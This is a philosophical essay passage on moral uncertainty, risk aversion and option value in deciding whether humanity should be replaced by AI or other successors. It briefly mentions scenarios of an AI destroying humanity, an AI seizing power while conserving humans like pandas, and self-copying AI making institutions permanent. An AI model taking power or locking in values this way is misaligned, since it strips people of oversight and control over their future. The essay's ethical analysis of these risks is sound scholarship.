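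Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, calls the search for a theory of choice under moral uncertainty "doomed to failure". He argues that ignorance of facts about the world can excuse us because those facts may be impossible to discover, whereas moral facts are accessible in principle. But the thousandth digit of π is also accessible in principle, and someone who has to bet on it before working it out still needs a way to decide. Philosophers haven't settled how to value a life in two and a half thousand years, so being able to find the answer in principle doesn't help much with a choice we have to make now.

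Greaves and Ord call the sceptics' advice to act on the true moral theory singularly unhelpful. A sceptic can reply that the advice is still correct, since there may be no general rule that helps everyone who is ignorant of morality. That may be so, but a person deciding whether to make way for successors can't follow the advice if she doesn't know which theory is true.

### Caution about risk

Even someone who is certain about what is valuable may not want to maximise its expected amount. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At the first she is sure to see 49 new species, and at the second she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected number, 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable, even if every new species would give her the same pleasure.

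Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that permits this kind of caution. We start with the value of the worst outcome, and then add each improvement on it, multiplied by a reduced probability of doing at least that well:

*V*₁ + (*V*₂ − *V*₁) × *P*₂ᵏ + (*V*₃ − *V*₂) × *P*₃ᵏ + …

Here *V*₁ is the worst value, *V*₂ the next worst, and *P*₂ the probability of getting at least *V*₂. If the exponent *k* is 1, this is ordinary expected value. Higher exponents give more weight to bad outcomes. When *k* is 1.38, the birdwatcher prefers a guaranteed 39 species to the even chance of 100.

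Pettigrew then applies the theory to four possible human futures. One unit is a year of life at an extraordinarily high level of happiness.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| A mediocre long future or a shorter happy one | Nearly 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| A billion years of misery | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

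The happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, so survival has by far the higher expected value. But with an exponent of 1.5, the 1-in-100,000 chance of great happiness counts as about 1 in 32 million and the 1-in-10-million chance of misery counts as about 1 in 7 million, so the misery outweighs the happiness. Mogensen calculates that extinction ranks above survival once the exponent exceeds about 1.38, which is only moderate caution.

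Pettigrew suggests that even people who don't mind risk may have to be cautious on behalf of others. He imagines a climber who leads a roped group of eight and must decide, without asking the rest, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because the possible harm is serious and the more cautious members' wishes deserve extra weight. He doesn't conclude that we should hasten extinction, and he leaves open whether the argument instead counts against the theory of value or the consequentialism he assumed.

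Mogensen replies that extinction is itself risky. Animals would survive many of the disasters that could kill us, and another technological power might take our place, possibly the artificial intelligence that destroyed us. That power's values would be harder to predict than ours, so our own survival may be safer. This reply is especially relevant to replacement, since a cautious person has to worry about miserable or cruel successors as well as miserable humans.

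He also shows that uncertainty about welfare elsewhere can change a cautious person's preferences. Suppose she can add 2 units of welfare to the world for certain, or have an even chance of adding 1 or 4. With an exponent of 2, the gamble is worth 1.75, so she should take the 2 units. But if the rest of the world contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, taking the 2 units scores 5.4 and the gamble scores 5.57, so she should take the gamble. Both options are now risky, so the gamble's extra risk matters less.

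Mogensen adds a similar uncertainty to Pettigrew's model. He supposes there is a 60% chance that life exists only on Earth, a 20% chance that welfare elsewhere totals 10²⁵ units, and a 20% chance that it totals −10²⁵. Survival is then better even with an exponent as high as 21. He admits that these assumptions are very crude. It is also strange that our reason to survive should depend on the happiness of distant aliens whom we cannot affect. The calculation may therefore be better evidence against this theory of risk than for the value of human survival.

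A person might be unsure how cautious to be, as well as what is valuable. Averaging over the plausible theories would make this person somewhat cautious, since Mogensen knows of nobody who thinks we should seek out risk on behalf of future people, but it needn't make her favour extinction. In Pettigrew's model, if most of her credence is in a risk-aversion exponent of 2, about 2% credence in ordinary expected value is enough to put survival ahead. She can hardly rely on this result, though, if she rejects expected moral value because it lets small credences decide large questions.

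*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* argues against Pettigrew that we can't simply consult the attitudes of future generations, because our choices affect which people will exist and how they will feel about risk. It adds that even a very cautious person might do better to reduce the dangers humanity will face than to avoid them by ending humanity.

Caution can also count against successors. On the total view, replacing humans with successors at 80 required about a 63% chance that the successors would have any welfare. With an exponent of 1.38, the required chance rises to about 71%, if the human future is certain to contain the good lives described. If humans might become miserable or cause enormous suffering, caution could favour the successors.

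## Whether to keep the choice open

Someone who can't settle how to weigh the theories, or how cautious to be, might prefer to put off the decision. Bostrom made the best-known case for this in 2013. He argued that if we are profoundly unsure of our ultimate aims, preserving "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly" has great option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until we know more.

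In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, Rozendal (2019) gives three conditions for an option to be valuable. We must be unsure whether we will want it, losing it must be hard to reverse, and someone must later be able to choose with better information. Rozendal accepts that human survival meets the first two conditions but doubts that it meets the third.

### Which choice is easier to undo

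Bostrom's argument about extinction and similar catastrophes also applies to replacement by successors. If humans survive another thousand years, they can still create successors then, but if successors replace us next century and turn out to feel nothing, there may be nobody left to regret it. MacAskill made a similar point about extinction in 2014, arguing that people who survive can always let humanity die out later.

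The same reasoning led Christiano to prefer aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor. He saw no sign that, by the time we could build such machines, we would have satisfactory answers about what kinds of life should exist. A person can agree with him and still expect artificial minds to fill most of the universe eventually.

Replacement might be partly reversible. Successors could store human genomes and raise children from them if they came to think our extinction was a mistake. Someone who cares only about welfare could be satisfied with that, but a conservative might object that the culture had died and strangers had revived the species. A small surviving population would be a better safeguard. A population of one million growing by 1% a year would reach eight billion in about nine hundred years.

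Humanity's survival alone doesn't keep the choice open. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the research organisation Forethought describes an AI that takes power from humans but conserves the species, much as people now conserve giant pandas. Humans would survive, but they would have no more say than pandas do now in what happens to the rest of the planet.

People could also lose options by creating successors too early, even if no human made way for them. Shulman and Bostrom discuss Nicholas Agar's argument that we have reason not to create beings with a greater potential for well-being than ours, because we might then owe them our resources. Even if we didn't owe them everything, we couldn't simply change our minds and switch them off. Keeping the choice open therefore means being slow both to create large numbers of successors and to make way for them.

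Bostrom's principle allows beings other than humans to recognise value, so a handover to successors who were better at it than we are might preserve the ability he cared about. Bentham's Bulldog favours giving power to reflective machines partly for this reason. But we would first have to find out whether they were better judges, which is a reason to wait. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests a middle course, in which AIs manage urgent risks while humans keep control of long-run questions such as what to do with the resources of space.

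### What waiting could be worth

We can estimate the value of waiting with a method that MacAskill and colleagues explain using an ice-cream seller. He can rent a beach stall for $10, and he will take in $50 if it is sunny and nothing if it rains, which he thinks are equally likely. Without a forecast, he should rent the stall, for an expected profit of $15. With a perfect forecast, he would rent it only on a sunny day, and his expected profit would be $20. The forecast is therefore worth up to $5 to him.

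Suppose a human future is worth 5,000. A successor future is worth 8,000 with probability 0.7, and otherwise nothing, because the successors would have no experiences. If we must choose now, replacement has the higher expected value:

0.7 × 8,000 = 5,600

If we could first learn which kind of successors they would be, we would make way for the good ones and keep the human future otherwise:

0.7 × 8,000 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 7,100

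Waiting is worth up to 1,500, the difference between the two. So even someone who now thinks replacement is the better option has a strong reason to delay it.

Information is valuable only if it might change what we do. At a 99% chance of good successors, learning the truth would be worth only 50, since we would almost certainly go ahead anyway. This information would be worth the most, 1,875, at a 62.5% chance, where the two futures look equally good.

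Real evidence would be imperfect. If a test of the successors gave the right answer 80% of the time, acting on its results would yield 6,380, so the test would be worth 780. A test that was right 58% of the time would be worth nothing, because replacement would still look slightly better than the human future even after a bad result.

The same method works for moral questions. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, a student must decide whether her career should benefit her family or many more strangers abroad. With their invented numbers, she should be willing to spend just over 16 of her 40 working years studying ethics if this would settle how much each group counts. They add that this is the most she should be willing to spend, and that a few years might teach her most of what she needs.

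Rozendal is less hopeful, because even very valuable moral information may not be worth much effort to seek if we are unlikely to find it. Agreement about population ethics looks a long way off, and we may not know for a very long time whether successors are conscious. In the example, waiting would be worth 150 if it had only a 10% chance of revealing the truth.

Even that figure holds only if people who learned nothing would eventually go ahead with replacement. If they waited forever, they would get the human future, worth 5,000, which is less than the 5,600 they could have expected at the start. Rozendal notes more generally that doing nothing is also a choice. Setting a date to reconsider could keep people from making that choice by default. Forethought suggests that treaties on space and on the rights of digital minds should lapse unless governments renew them, and a ban on replacement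 could work the same way.

### Whether anyone would use the option well

Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt that we could rely on later generations to use their options. They ask whether our descendants would refrain from settling space if settlement would make things worse. Our descendants would need better values or better judgement than ours, and they would have to act on what they knew despite strong economic incentives. They would also have to cooperate closely, since a single group could start settling space without the others. Modest progress on each of these points wouldn't be enough.

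People with all these virtues would probably have made the future good already. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. In their model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option of not settling space adds only 0.07.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* develops the same objection. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who argues that people worry most about things going wrong by accident and passing a point of no return, not about a future controlled by careful, compassionate thinkers. Gloor still sees some option value, since our descendants will know more than we do and may discover considerations that change the whole question. One commenter on the essay says the argument works best for keeping one's own options open, since humanity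 as a whole may choose something she would find horrifying. Another says that nobody else would be reassured if machines paused for a long reflection on whether their paperclips should be green or blue.

These objections are strong against relying on our descendants to end a terrible future. They are weaker in the worked example, where the human future is already good and the option is to replace it with something better. People living in that future could well be wise enough to make that decision. But if humans became cruel, they would be unlikely to make way for kinder successors, even if the case for doing so were clear.

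The table shows how much risk of each failure we could accept in the example before immediate replacement became the better choice. It assumes that if nothing goes wrong, people learn the truth and act on it.

| What might go wrong while we wait | Value of the result | Waiting is better if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| People learn the truth but keep the human future regardless | 5,000 | 71% |
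| Humanity dies out and nobody follows | 0 | 21% |
| A cruel regime takes control for ever | −5,000 | 12% |

Waiting can therefore be the better choice even with a good deal of stubbornness, but only if the risk of disaster is much smaller. The comparison overstates the value of replacement, though, because it leaves out the possibility of miserable successors. If bad successors would make the future worth −5,000 instead of nothing, immediate replacement would be worth only 4,100, and waiting would be worth a risk of a cruel regime of up to about 25%.

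### Decisions that last for ever

The cruel regime matters so much because it might never end. Dictators have always died, but Forethought thinks values and institutions could become permanent this century, and considers this at least as likely as extinction. An AI that enforced a constitution could make exact copies of itself, keep backups in many places and check later versions against the original. A human dictator might not need such technology at first. Someone who seized power for ten years could use them to secure another twenty, then use advanced AI to make their rule permanent.

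Space settlement could also lock in a particular future. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack because of the vast distances between them. If so, the first groups to arrive could hold their territory indefinitely and preserve their values there. Anthony DiGiovanni warns that civilisations that spread before reflecting together might be too far apart to coordinate afterwards.

Protecting human survival can sometimes mean closing off other options. In an example from Forethought, governments could remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the world government and 99 without it. Someone who wanted only to avoid extinction would choose the world government despite its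 lower expected value. In addition to the 5% loss, the world government would reduce the moral diversity that might later help people discover they had been wrong.

Forethought recommends postponing some irreversible decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims on resources in space, and spreading power widely before anyone makes the other irreversible decisions. These measures would help whether the long-term future belonged to humans, successors or both.

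### Who pays for delay

If Bostrom's 2026 estimates of how far advanced AI could lengthen people's lives are roughly right, people now alive might lose a great deal by waiting. But this is mainly a reason to develop medicine quickly. A machine could cure diseases without replacing humanity, so we could have the cures and still take our time deciding whether to be replaced. The two are hard to separate only if the machines that could provide the cures could also take over.

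Delay also means that some successors never exist, which counts as a loss on the total view. But if successors would otherwise flourish for a billion years, starting a century late would lose only one ten-millionth of their future. In the example, that is 0.0008 out of 8,000, which is trivial compared with the possible benefit of 1,500. Delay is seriously bad only if it might make a good successor future impossible, or if those who wait suffer badly in the meantime. Animals on factory farms would have the strongest complaint against delay if the successors would have treated them better.

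### Sharing the future

We may not need to choose one kind of future for the whole universe. Forethought argues that groups with different values may divide the resources of space between them, so the future could achieve any fraction of its possible value, not just nearly all or nearly none. Humans and their successors could also divide resources this way.

An even split decided today would not raise expected value in the example. Humans would contribute 2,500 and successors an expected 2,800, for a total of 5,300, which is less than the 5,600 from complete replacement. Its attraction is that the worst result would be 2,500 instead of nothing. Sharing does much better if we can learn from it. Suppose we irrevocably gave successors a tenth of the resources and found out from watching them whether their lives were good. We could then decide what to do with the rest:

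0.1 × 5,600 + 0.9 × 7,100 = 6,950

That is only 150 less than we could expect if we learned the truth before giving anything away. The result depends on humans keeping control of the other nine tenths during the trial.

Sharing can also satisfy people who would still disagree after the trial. A future in which humans keep 1% of the resources, like the compromise that Shulman and Bostrom propose, could satisfy supporters of the total view, conservatives and people who count only those now alive. But for a person who counts the welfare of every future human and of no successor, that future is worth only 50 out of a possible 5,000. Sharing works when supporters of all but one of the competing theories could get most of what they value from a small share. It works badly when supporters of two theories value every extra planet as much as the last, because any gain for one side is a loss for the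 other.

How each share is used also matters. Forethought points out that if value has an upper limit, a modest share of resources might be enough to get close to it, but only if nobody uses the rest to produce something bad. A peaceful human solar system wouldn't make up for a galaxy of suffering servants. Shulman and Bostrom therefore want any compromise to include measures against creating extremely bad lives, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, think bargaining between groups with different values could plausibly lead to a very good future, but warn that threats could cancel the gains, for example if a group threatened to create suffering unless others gave it more.

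Scarcity could return even if everyone started out rich, because digital minds might multiply until they had used up the available resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds. Suppose a government can afford 100 units a year for each of ten billion humans. If a trillion digital minds join them and the budget stays the same, each recipient gets about one unit, which might be enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a person. A government trying to do the most good with the money might pay for a year of a digital mind's life instead of a day of a human's, and the digital minds would also have nearly all the votes.

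Limits on copying would prevent much of this, and they needn't be based on prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, we would probably restrict that too, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child. Anyone who could copy themselves before an election might have to share one vote among the copies.

Another safeguard would be to design most digital minds to want humans to keep their share. Shulman and Bostrom think this could be defensible, since people already accept the cost of protecting minorities with expensive needs. But they recognise that many people would object to parents who engineered a child's genes to guarantee particular loyalties. Limits on copying are easier to justify than designing minds to consent to what benefits their designers, because we could accept the same limits ourselves.
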